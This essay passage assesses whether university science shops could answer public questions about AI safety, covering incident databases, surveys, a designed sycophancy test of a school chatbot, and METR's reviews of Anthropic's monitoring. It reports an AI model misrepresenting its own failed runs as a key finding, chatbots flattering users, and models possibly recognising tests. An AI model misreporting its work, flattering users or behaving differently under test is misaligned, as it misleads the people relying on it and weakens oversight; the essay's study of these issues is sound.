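The two approaches could also be combined. The 2015 juries might have sorted the 11,700 questions by whether each needed an existing answer, a student project or a research programme. Science shops could then have taken on only a small part of the student projects. Groningen's shops handle about 100 questions a year, so even 1% of the submissions would have kept them busy for more than a year.

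## How public questions about AI reach researchers now

Suppose a parents' association wants to know whether companion chatbots, which people use as friends, make lonely teenagers lonelier. In late 2026 it could take the question to an ordinary science shop, but no science shop specialising in AI is known to exist or be planned. Most of the channels built for AI would collect opinions, as public consultations do, or record cases of harm, as incident databases and regulators do, rather than research the question. The few known examples of research that started from an outsider's question about AI are a science shop project in Groningen and some studies that researchers carried out together with the people an algorithm affected.

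### AI projects at science shops

In the Groningen project, philosophy students worked with a regional newspaper on concerns about letting an algorithm select the news. The project shows that such a question can reach a university from an outside organisation. But Mulder describes it in one sentence, with no date, newspaper name or result, so it is unclear whether the newspaper changed anything.

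Civil society groups can still bring questions to universities. The University of Groningen (2025) asks every year for philosophical questions from society, and groups of students work on them for a semester in a course called Philosophy Outside the Walls. In spring 2025, one group took a question from a foundation that protects the Onlanden, a wetland near the city, and was concerned about visitors who exercise there with earphones in and pay no attention to nature. The students designed a brochure that invites people to look at the place as a gull or a willow might, and the foundation now uses it. A newspaper with doubts about an algorithm could expect similar help, with a few students working for a few months to produce something practical.

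AI takes up little of the Groningen shops' work. Only two titles in the publication lists of the University of Groningen's *Jaarbericht 2025* (2026) refer to it, in a year with 113 open-access publications. One publication compares how people discussed chess computers in the 1990s with how they discuss large language models in the creative industries. The other is a blog post from the sustainability office, "AI in Academia - Smart, but Not Very Green". The titles do not show whether an outside group asked for either. Other projects, such as a study of health apps, could also involve AI without naming it in the title.

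Groningen's student law clinic gives free advice on privacy, copyright and other questions about information technology, and promises an answer within two weeks. The University of Groningen says the growing use of AI tools is one reason this area of law matters more. The clinic could probably tell an employee whether an employer may put staff records into a chatbot. It could not find out what the chatbot's developer does with the records, because that requires an investigation rather than legal advice.

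In a column in the same annual report, Vincent Hazelhoff, a staff member at the language and culture shop, asked how farmers in Borgercompagnie or elderly Turkish residents in Veendam would benefit from a planned "AI factory" with a supercomputer. The university plans to invest in the factory, and €60 million is to come from money that the government gave the region as compensation for earthquake damage. A student could study Hazelhoff's question, for instance by interviewing both groups and comparing their needs with the factory's plans. So far, no client has brought the question to the shop.

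French science shops could also take questions about AI. Université de Toulouse's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt Boutique des Sciences* (2025) invited associations, schools, local authorities, companies, media and groups of citizens to apply, and offered money to begin exploring their questions. The parents' association would qualify. The shop at Université Lyon 2 (2026) says it can fund only a limited number of projects a year. For groups that have their own money, it will also help define a question, recruit students and find researchers. Neither shop has a known AI project, which may reflect what people ask as much as what the shops accept.

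### Studies with the people an algorithm affects

In 2020, people who delivered groceries for Shipt, an American company, suspected that a new, unpublished pay formula had cut their earnings. Willy Solis, one of the workers, began collecting pay records from others, and Dana Calacci, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a tool to analyse them. Workers texted screenshots of their pay, and the tool read the amounts and let each worker compare earnings before and after the change. More than 200 workers took part, and about 40% of them were earning less under the new formula.

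This case closely resembles a science shop project. The workers didn't need to see the algorithm because they wanted to know how much they were paid under it, and they already had the receipts. Workers who suspected a pay cut may have been more likely to send screenshots, so the share of workers whose pay was cut could have been lower across the whole company.

Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, worked with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence. In 2022 they published an audit of VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. The auditors had no access to the system, so they interviewed 31 women whose cases had gone through it and analysed public data. Such interviews can show how police asked their questions and whether frightened women understood them, but 31 women are too few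 to measure how often the risk estimate is wrong.

Neither study went through a permanent office that takes requests, so the next group of delivery workers with a similar suspicion would have to find a researcher like Calacci on its own.

### Incident reports

People whom an AI system has already harmed have more channels available to them. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, whose editors index the reports and make them searchable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes the editors' definition of an incident, which covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The parents could report that a chatbot had urged a particular teenager to drop her friends, but their general question about loneliness would not fit the report form.

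The database is growing steadily. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that it gained 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, 109 in the next three months, and 148 from May to July, which brought the highest incident number to 1,618. During the second period, Atherton was searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. The summer increase does not show that AI did more harm in those months because, as Atherton explains, many entries concern older events and systematic searches produce clusters, such as a group of reports from Kosovo.

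A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, some twelve times as many. Part of the difference comes from double counting. The monitor's software finds both in news articles and groups the articles over a four-day window, so if a newspaper reports a chatbot's bad medical advice in March and the resulting lawsuit in June, the monitor may count two incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* still treats such counts as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. The monitor will also miss whatever journalists do not cover, such as a benefits office's error that only one family notices.

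Other databases accept reports. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists the AIAAIC Repository, which independent researchers set up for incidents and controversies, and the AI Vulnerability Database, which also covers technical weaknesses. Volunteers and non-profit groups do most of this work. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) therefore suggests that governments support independent databases, partly to check what companies report about themselves.

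Like science shops, the AI Incident Database has funding problems. It needs lasting funds as well as project grants. Its parent organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, announced a one-year trial of partnerships with AI safety and compliance organisations, which get early access to data and a direct say in how the database develops. The partnerships may keep the database open, but the people who submit reports get no such say.

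A report can still contribute to research, because scholars use the databases as data. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the AI Incident Database's reports by cause and type of harm. It tags 51% as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos, which show people doing or saying things they never did or said. Of the 426 incidents in the misuse category, 329 involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

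Other researchers look for the causes of a single incident. In 2024 Mylius used a language model to suggest possible causes for a fault-tree analysis, in which an investigator starts from the harm and works backwards through everything that had to go wrong. For a scam with a cloned voice, one branch might be the ease of copying the voice and another a bank that approved the transfer without checking. The victim might learn something from this, but investigators do such work mainly to prevent the next case. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as at an early stage in AI safety. It lists the purpose of incident reports among the unsolved problems, which makes it hard to decide what to ask people who report incidents, and harder still to decide what they should get back.

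### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act complain to the national market surveillance authority. A regulator can demand documents that database editors do not usually see. The right to complain was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and there is no known EU-wide count of complaints yet.

Authorities must take complaints into account in their supervision, but the Act does not require them to study the matter for the person who complained. A complaint also has to concern a breach of the rules, and a chatbot could comply with the Act and still make teenagers lonelier. The parents would need the evidence they were looking for about its effects before they knew whether they had anything to complain about.

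### Consultations on how AI should behave

AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. Participants voted online on one another's statements and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into principles and trained an experimental model on them. It showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's own principles and was about as good at language and mathematics.

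In 2024 Anthropic gave its commercial Claude 3 models a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, drawn from the public's contributions to the consultation. This is a more direct effect than most science shop reports can be shown to have had. However, Anthropic chose the subject and decided what to do with the result. Participants could say that a chatbot should not encourage dependence, but they had no way to request research into whether it did.

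In 2023 OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. It had received nearly 1,000 applications. The public took part in the experiments, but the teams had chosen the research questions. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of about 1,000 people in various countries on its rules for model behaviour, and changed some of the rules in response.

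Governments and universities mostly consult people about policy or research. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people as part of the Public Voices in AI project. They reported in March 2025 that 72% would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it, up from 62% two years earlier. Ministers can use this finding to gauge demand for regulation, but it contains no question that a researcher could take up.

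In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, a citizens' council of about 40 residents met for four sessions to discuss how researchers and society could shape AI research together, according to the University of Tübingen's *“AI and Freedom” citizens’ council* (2025). Unlike survey respondents, members had time to learn about the subject. They could advise politicians and researchers but had no research budget of their own, and the project team openly discussed the limits of the council's influence.

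Smaller German projects help people put their experiences into words. In Konstanz, four sociology students turned a seminar idea into a city-wide project in three months. They chose the question themselves and used interactive posters and an "AI Action Day" to collect residents' views, which Tichonenko and Lintz describe as ambivalent. Paderborn researchers developed workshops for people from all walks of life. Nils Klowait, one of the researchers, explains in TRR 318's *Co-Construction Workshops* that people first have to learn to talk about AI and ask questions. Science shop coordinators do something similar when they refine a client's question, but they then look for someone to answer it.

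### What the public wants researchers to study

Most surveys measure how people feel about AI. Our World in Data's *Artificial Intelligence* includes a November 2026 comparison of five surveys, which found that more Americans were negative than positive however the pollsters phrased the question. A negative answer might come from someone afraid of losing a job or from someone tired of fake pictures, and those two people would want different research.

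A Dutch survey asked about research directly. In March 2024 the polling company Ipsos I&O invited about 3,000 members of its panel, and 1,327 replied. It recruits the panel by random sampling, so enthusiasts cannot sign themselves up. Respondents wrote down what interested and worried them about AI, looked at ten examples of its use and then chose three research themes from a list of twelve. The three most popular, according to van der Burg and van den Ende, were:

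| Theme | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Fake news, fake photos and polarisation | 58% |
| Power relations and concentration of power | 37% |
| Surveillance and freedom | 33% |

The first theme was the favourite in every age, education and ethnic group. In their own words, respondents said little about polarisation and much more about no longer being able to tell what was real. Many also feared that people would become less intelligent if they left their thinking to AI.

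The list of themes limited what people could choose. Waag (2023), a research organisation in Amsterdam, had gathered public input for the AI and big data part of the National Research Agenda, first in panels with 32 people and then in a questionnaire for 64 more. Most came from Waag's own network. A problem that none of these 96 people raised could not become a national priority a year later. The survey is also more than two years old, and companion chatbots and AI agents might rank higher today.

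The public's first choice matches the incident reports, in which deepfake videos are common, but the two sources are not independent. The AI Incident Database draws heavily on news coverage, and people also learn about AI from the news, so a wave of articles about deepfakes would raise both figures.

No known study compares the public's questions with the work of AI safety researchers, who try to prevent serious harm from AI, including harm from systems that escape human control. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) makes a related comparison. It compares 320 incidents involving 47 AI companies, drawn from 1,130 entries in the AI Incident Database, with those companies' policies for reporting flaws. It also looks at which problems academic papers on AI security cover. Such a comparison can show whether researchers study the failures that occur, but incident records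 can miss what the public wants to know. For example, people may ask how likely loss of control is long before any database has a serious case to record. Only 2% of the incidents that MIT classified arose before a system's release, when researchers would hope to catch such a problem.

The Dutch respondents' worries about control were mostly about who has it. They described a technology that ordinary people cannot check, run by companies and governments that may not serve the public interest. A safety researcher who read that they worried about "control" might assume they feared a model that deceives its developers or resists being switched off. Someone would have to ask the respondents which they meant before starting a study, but in a survey nobody is responsible for asking.

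Van der Burg and van den Ende recommended a place where people could get information about AI and report problems, and research programmes in which society commissions work alongside government, science and business. Waag's earlier panels had a formal link to a budget, since their results were meant to inform the 2024 round of the National Research Agenda's grants for large consortia. It is unclear whether any consortium took up a theme because the public had chosen it. The parents' association could hardly have applied for such a grant by itself, so for now a science shop is its best chance of an answer.

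## Whether a science shop could answer AI safety questions

There seems to be no published proposal for a science shop on AI safety, so any judgement of the idea has to rest on the record of existing shops and recent research on AI. How much a shop could do depends on what an answer would require. Some questions need only a search of existing research, while others need a test of a public chatbot or records that only the developer has. Others call for a forecast or a value judgement, which no study can settle. These categories are an inference, and the requests in the table are invented.

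| What the answer requires | Example | What a shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Existing research | Can developers stop chatbots from agreeing with everything? | Explain the published findings within days |
| A test of a public model | Does the schools' homework chatbot agree with pupils' mistakes? | Run a student project over a few months |
| A developer's internal records | Would the company notice if its AI misbehaved? | Explain what outsiders know and refer the rest |
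| A forecast or value judgement | Should a town avoid AI in case people lose control of it? | Set out the disagreement without a verdict |

One request can combine several of these. The parents who asked about companion chatbots could within weeks get a summary of existing studies on loneliness. If the studies disagreed, a better answer might require following teenagers for a year or more, which is too much for a student thesis.

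### A question that existing research can answer

Some clients of a mental health charity report that chatbots they confided in agreed with their worst fears. The charity asks whether chatbots are dangerous. At intake, the coordinator learns that the charity is writing advice for clients and must decide whether to warn them off chatbots altogether or expect developers to fix the problem soon. The question becomes whether developers can reduce, and have reduced, a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

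*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that retrains other models to remove safety failures with little human help. The agent reduced sycophancy and other failures, and anyone can use it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study in which AI agents reduced ten such failures in small open models, which anyone can download and modify. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

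Developers can therefore reduce sycophancy, at least in experiments. Neither study shows how often the chatbots on clients' phones still agree with a delusion. The coordinator could tell the charity this within a week, and suggest that it keep the warning for now while asking the chatbot companies for figures from before and after any fix.

### A test of a school chatbot

The parents' councils of four secondary schools ask whether the homework chatbot their schools pay for is safe. A mathematics teacher has seen a pupil defend a wrong answer because the chatbot had approved it, and nobody turns out to be worried about rude or dangerous replies. The coordinator and the parents reword the question to ask whether the chatbot is more likely to give a wrong answer when the pupil has suggested one.

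Two students could test this in one term. With the teachers' help, they choose 200 questions, 50 each from mathematics, biology, history and Dutch. Each question has one clearly correct answer and one mistake that pupils often make. The students put every question to the chatbot in three versions, each in a new conversation:

- **Neutral:** the pupil asks the question without suggesting an answer.
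- **Mistaken:** the pupil suggests the common mistake and asks whether it is right.
- **Correct:** the pupil suggests the correct answer and asks whether it is right.

The main comparison is between the neutral version of each question and the mistaken version, in which the pupil suggests a wrong answer. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer to 5% of the neutral questions and 13% of the mistaken ones, the pupil's suggestion accounts for the difference of 8 percentage points, and the other 5 points are ordinary errors. The correct version, in which the pupil suggests the right answer, helps identify a chatbot that contradicts every suggestion, since such a chatbot would look excellent on the other two versions.

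Because both versions use the same questions, the margin of error depends on how many answers change between them. Let b be the share of questions that the chatbot gets right in the neutral version but wrong in the mistaken one, and c the share for which the reverse happens. With n questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference, b − c, is approximately:

1.96 × √[(b + c − (b − c)²) ÷ n]

If b is 10% and c is 2%, the difference is 8 points, and 200 questions give a margin of 4.7 points, so the true effect probably lies between 3 and 13 points. The test has about a 90% chance of detecting an 8-point effect. With only 50 questions per subject, the margin for a single subject is 9.3 points, so the students should not claim that the chatbot is worse at history than at biology.

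The messages should read like a pupil's, spelling mistakes included, because a chatbot that recognises a test might behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Two students should mark the replies separately, and a teacher should settle disagreements.

The work takes 90 to 100 hours, plus the analysis and report, if each question takes ten minutes to write, each conversation takes two minutes to run, and each marker takes two minutes to read each reply. The coordinator is the largest cost. Groningen handles about 29 research questions a year for each full-time post, which is nearly 60 hours of staff time per question, or about €2,900 at an assumed €50 an hour. Twelve hours of teachers' time would add €600, and access to the chatbot less than €100. The total of about €3,600 is roughly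 a tenth of the most that a Wageningen project could cost in 2022. It excludes the time of the students and their supervisor, which costs the shop nothing extra.

The schools would receive a page with the result, a few typical exchanges and perhaps advice that pupils ask the chatbot a question before telling it what they think. The test could not show whether pupils learn less, which would take a study of the pupils themselves, with their parents' consent. A later project could examine what happens when a pupil insists over several messages, using Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which AI agents create test situations for other models.

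### A question about a company's internal records

The works council of a hospital that uses Claude for administration asks whether Anthropic would notice if the model began to deceive people. At intake, the coordinator learns that the council wants to know how much it can rely on the company's assurances. The coordinator therefore changes the question to how Anthropic monitors its models and what outsiders have concluded about that monitoring.

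A student could begin with the public version of the risk report, in which Anthropic describes its monitoring at length and argues that there is little risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The student would then find an October 2026 review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the company's safeguards or training. They did not think the report came close to ruling out misalignment with confidence.

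Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made Jurkovic and colleagues think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This was what the hospital wanted to know. A careful student with only the public report would probably have given the hospital a more reassuring answer than the reviewers' findings support. However, the reviewers called their own work relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, though it did neither.

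METR's other reviews show that private material does not always decide the outcome. In May 2026 METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". They thought the report's evidence was inadequate and would probably have rejected its conclusion if they had seen nothing else. They accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. That evidence also included the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field, which an outsider could have noticed.

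By November, METR had far more access, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data. The reviewers agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative from the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore had less of the evidence they would need to check METR's judgement, even though better access had given that judgement a firmer basis.

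A science shop could explain all this to the hospital, including which conclusions rest on evidence that outsiders cannot see. It should not add its own verdict. It could refer the remaining question to METR or a regulator, and suggest that the works council ask the hospital a question it can answer, such as which patient records the model can open.

### A forecast and a value judgement

A residents' association asks whether AI will escape human control within ten years, and whether the municipality should therefore stop using it. The science shop's coordinator learns that the municipality is about to sign a five-year contract for software that sorts benefit applications. The research question becomes why experts disagree about losing control of AI, and which parts of the decision about the contract do not depend on which experts are right.

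Philosophy students could take on this question in a semester course like the one in Groningen. They would soon find that a single probability would mislead the residents. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even for the next few months. Ajeya Cotra works on such investigations with METR. The students could interview people with high and low estimates and ask what evidence would change their minds.

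The residents should decide how much inconvenience the town accepts to avoid a small chance of great harm. The students could hold an evening meeting for residents to discuss this, but should not decide for them. The students' written reply might also recommend precautions that make sense under any forecast, such as keeping staff who can process applications by hand and having a contract that the municipality can end early.

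### How many questions a shop could handle

At Groningen's ratio, a shop with two full-time posts would handle about 57 questions a year. AI questions could take less time than others because they rarely require a laboratory or depend on the season. The coordinator could also give the same answer to many clients, since a chatbot used in one town is usually sold in others too.

Other features of AI questions would also slow the work. Findings go out of date quickly, so the coordinator would have to check earlier answers before reusing them. There are fewer experts to call, and getting permission to test a product may take weeks. If half the questions took twice as long as Groningen's, the average time would rise by half and the shop would handle about 38 a year. Nobody has measured how long such questions take, so this only illustrates how much the estimate depends on the time per question.

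The ratio is also weak evidence of demand. Wageningen's staff answered most requests directly in 2022, and an AI shop's staff might do the same if most requests need only some reading. But one consultation in the city of Utrecht produced more than 1,200 questions, so a well-advertised AI shop could receive far more than it could answer. It would then need public criteria for choosing among them.

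### Access to models and protection for testers

Model access means what an outside researcher is allowed to see of an AI system or do with it, from ordinary use to examining its internal workings and training records. The school test needs only ordinary use. With an open model, a student can also retrain the model and inspect its internal workings, but the results may not apply to the product a client uses.

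Students are unlikely to face legal trouble for asking a chatbot about photosynthesis, but the risk rises if they try to get around its safeguards, because companies' terms of use often forbid this. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threat of a suspended account or a lawsuit discourages independent testing. It asks companies to promise not to suspend or sue researchers who act in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Without such a promise, a science shop's best protection is for the university to sign a written agreement with the supplier, so that the student does not carry the risk.

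Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers another route. It lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to public debate. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish the results free of charge. Science shops already meet most of these conditions. A supervisor would probably have to apply, since a student is unlikely to qualify alone.

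The article would help with a question about how a large social network's built-in chatbot affects teenagers. It does not cover a small supplier of homework software, and it covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it as a very large platform or search engine. Companies can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. The law therefore gives access to some data about use and harm, but no general right to a developer's training records.

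A science shop could not get access like METR's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and workspace in its offices, and kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. A company is unlikely to offer the same access to a new group of students every term.

### Scarce supervisors and short-lived models

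AI safety has more research topics than researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes progress on alignment as limited by the number of people who can do the work. A specialist who takes on a question from a parents' council has less time for other work.

The MATS research fellowship gives an idea of how much supervision specialised projects need. It placed about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*. At Groningen's rate of 1.5 students per question, 38 questions would involve 57 students. At the MATS ratio, these students would need nearly 50 mentors, far more than most universities could find.

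Most public questions do not need a specialist in alignment. A lecturer in education or statistics could supervise the school test, and a psychologist would be better suited to the mental health charity's question. For harder questions, a science shop could offer a list of well-prepared topics to fellowships like MATS, or to part-time programmes like SPAR, which also pair students with safety researchers. No programme is known to take topics from the public this way. A fellow who wants a career in the field may also prefer the mentor's own topic, since a paper on it would help more in finding a job than a leaflet for schools.

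Models also change faster than students can write about them. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested leading models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet. When Epoch repeated the exercise in November, both models had newer versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives the new Claude model 82% and the new GPT model 65%. A master's thesis begun in the spring would have described models that few people still used by the time the student graduated.

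Epoch's answer was to keep its tasks and run them again, and a science shop could do the same. If the students publish the 200 school questions with the marking rules, someone else can repeat the test on next year's chatbot in a few days. The repeat would cost much less than the original project and could show whether the chatbot had improved. But developers could train their models on published questions, so the students should keep perhaps a quarter of the 200 private.

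### Money from AI companies and findings that could do harm

AI companies would be obvious sponsors for such a shop because they have money and an interest in public trust. The dispute over METR shows that sponsors can damage a shop's credibility even without giving orders. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away, and is not really independent. Gyges relies partly on METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

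Anthropic accepts the principle behind this criticism. It wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need to be independent of the company they evaluate and should own no shares in it. The disagreement is about whether METR meets this standard. METR's reviewers published several findings unwelcome to Anthropic, which is some evidence of independence, but they could publish only within limits that Anthropic set.

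A university-funded coordinator would have less to lose by offending a company. The shop could accept free use of a model for a test if it disclosed this and gave the developer no say over the question or the publication. It should refuse the developer's money for salaries. The chemistry shop in Amsterdam gradually let paying clients determine most of its research, without any company having to ask it to drop a question.

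Science shops usually require that results become public, which causes another difficulty. Suppose students testing the school chatbot happen to find a simple way to make it explain how to produce a poison. Publishing the exact wording would help other schools check their own software, but it would also help anyone who wanted the recipe. Anthropic says it withholds some safety information partly because publishing it could help malicious actors. It also cites commercial sensitivity, which a science shop has less reason to respect.

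The shop should agree on a procedure with the client at intake. It would report a dangerous flaw to the developer first, set a deadline for fixing it, and then publish the finding without the exact wording. Science shops already allow clients a short embargo, so they are used to delaying publication. Requests mainly about weapons or breaking into computers should go to specialists from the start. A developer might still call an embarrassing result dangerous to delay its publication, so someone outside both the company and the project should decide what to leave out.

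### How much of the work AI could do

Many clients could skip the science shop and ask a chatbot. This might work well for the mental health charity's question, because a good model can find and summarise published studies in minutes. But a client who asks the wrong question would get a fluent answer to it, and a school might reasonably hesitate to ask a company's chatbot about its own safety. A coordinator could use the same tools with more care, though the time saved would depend on the step.

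AI does best where someone has already defined the problem and how to measure success. In its August 2026 study, Anthropic also asked 28 experienced researchers to find methods for reducing the ten failures, with up to eight hours each. The AI agents' best methods beat all of the researchers' methods. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety and the researchers 20%. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

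The contest suited the agents, which could keep testing and revising their methods while the people had one working day. But it is still good evidence that AI can do skilled technical work on a well-understood failure. The school project began with a broader question, whether a chatbot was safe, and someone had to find out about the mathematics lesson and realise that flattery and ignorance needed separate measurements. After that, an AI agent could have run the 600 conversations overnight.

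Choosing which requests deserve a project is harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and checked whether they preferred the same proposal in each pair as experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing.

Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, since experts can share a prejudice. Anthropic argues that nothing better exists for judgements so hard to verify, and it used only cases on which people agreed. The proposals also came from professional research, not from residents' associations. Still, a shop that let a model rank its requests would have little reason to trust the order. Judging whether a proposed method would work is a separate task, and Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoundnessBench* that few tests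 check whether models can do this before anyone spends time and money. They built one from 1,099 machine learning proposals.

Epoch's tests are closer to the work of a science shop, because they include planning research and analysing data. In October, Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on those that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A student who relied on it could have wrongly told four schools that their chatbot fails on about one question in five.

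In November, none of the six models that Hong tested met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so a science shop should not let a model evaluate its own report.

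Partial help can still save time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a piece of training software run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one programming task, and it compared two models rather than AI with no AI.

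Suppose nevertheless that a coordinator spends 20 of the 60 hours per question on reading and drafting, and that AI makes this part 1.8 times as fast. This would save about 9 hours per question and raise capacity from 29 questions to about 34 per post. Even if reading and drafting took no time, capacity would only reach about 43, because the coordinator would still spend 40 hours per question meeting clients, finding supervisors and keeping students on track.

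### The case for such a channel

Van der Burg and van den Ende came closest to recommending an AI science shop when they called for a public information and reporting point and for research that society helps to commission. A science shop could take on some of the smaller questions within the subjects their respondents chose, but it could not steer a national budget towards those subjects.

Cotra makes a more general argument for involving outsiders. People who work outside AI companies would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than insiders from fast progress, so they would probably strike a different balance between safety and speed. They cannot take much part in the debate now because the companies hold most of the information. Cotra proposes that companies and evaluators publish far more of their evidence. The argument is about scientists, not parents' councils, so applying it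 to a science shop is an inference. But if more evidence were published, outsiders could answer some questions that only insiders can answer now, and a shop could explain the evidence to people who would never read a risk report on their own.

Hess's idea of undone science supports the same conclusion. A company has good reason to study whether its model helps customers write software, and safety researchers study whether it might deceive its developers. Neither has much reason to check whether a homework product in four schools flatters teenagers who are bad at mathematics. That study would cost little and interest few journals, so it is the kind of work existing science shops do well.

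### The case against it

Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in advanced models and in the ways that tests can mislead, and it gives METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, also stressed expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. Students would usually have neither the expertise nor the access. If a science shop wrongly declared a product safe, schools might trust its verdict more than they would have trusted the supplier's.

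This is a strong argument against letting students judge whether an advanced model could cause a catastrophe. It is weaker against the school test, where the method is simple, anyone can repeat it, and the schools would otherwise have no evidence. The shop would have to word its replies narrowly, because students could defend a finding such as "the chatbot agreed with 20 of 200 common mistakes in October" but not a general claim that the chatbot is safe.

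The shortage of researchers that Wen and colleagues describe supports another objection, though they do not make it. If AI could soon cause serious harm, perhaps the few people who understand it should work on preventing that before they study flattery in homework software. The reply is that a well-run shop would mostly use other people's time. This reply is weaker if the shop takes many questions about loss of control, because those would need the same few specialists.

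Gyges's criticism of METR would also apply to a science shop. A shop funded by a university would be more independent of AI companies than METR is, but it would have fewer staff. It could inform people who use AI, but it would have no authority to hold a developer to its promises.

The most practical objection may come from university boards, which could argue, as in Leiden and Twente, that the faculties can do the work themselves. A separate AI shop would also be vulnerable in the next round of cuts and would have to build the contacts with local groups that existing shops already have. Adding half a post to one of those shops would avoid both problems. At the assumed €50 an hour, this would cost about €41,000 a year and pay for roughly 10 to 14 questions. The coordinator could record what each request needed, including requests the shop turned away, and ask every client two years later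 what they had done with the reply.
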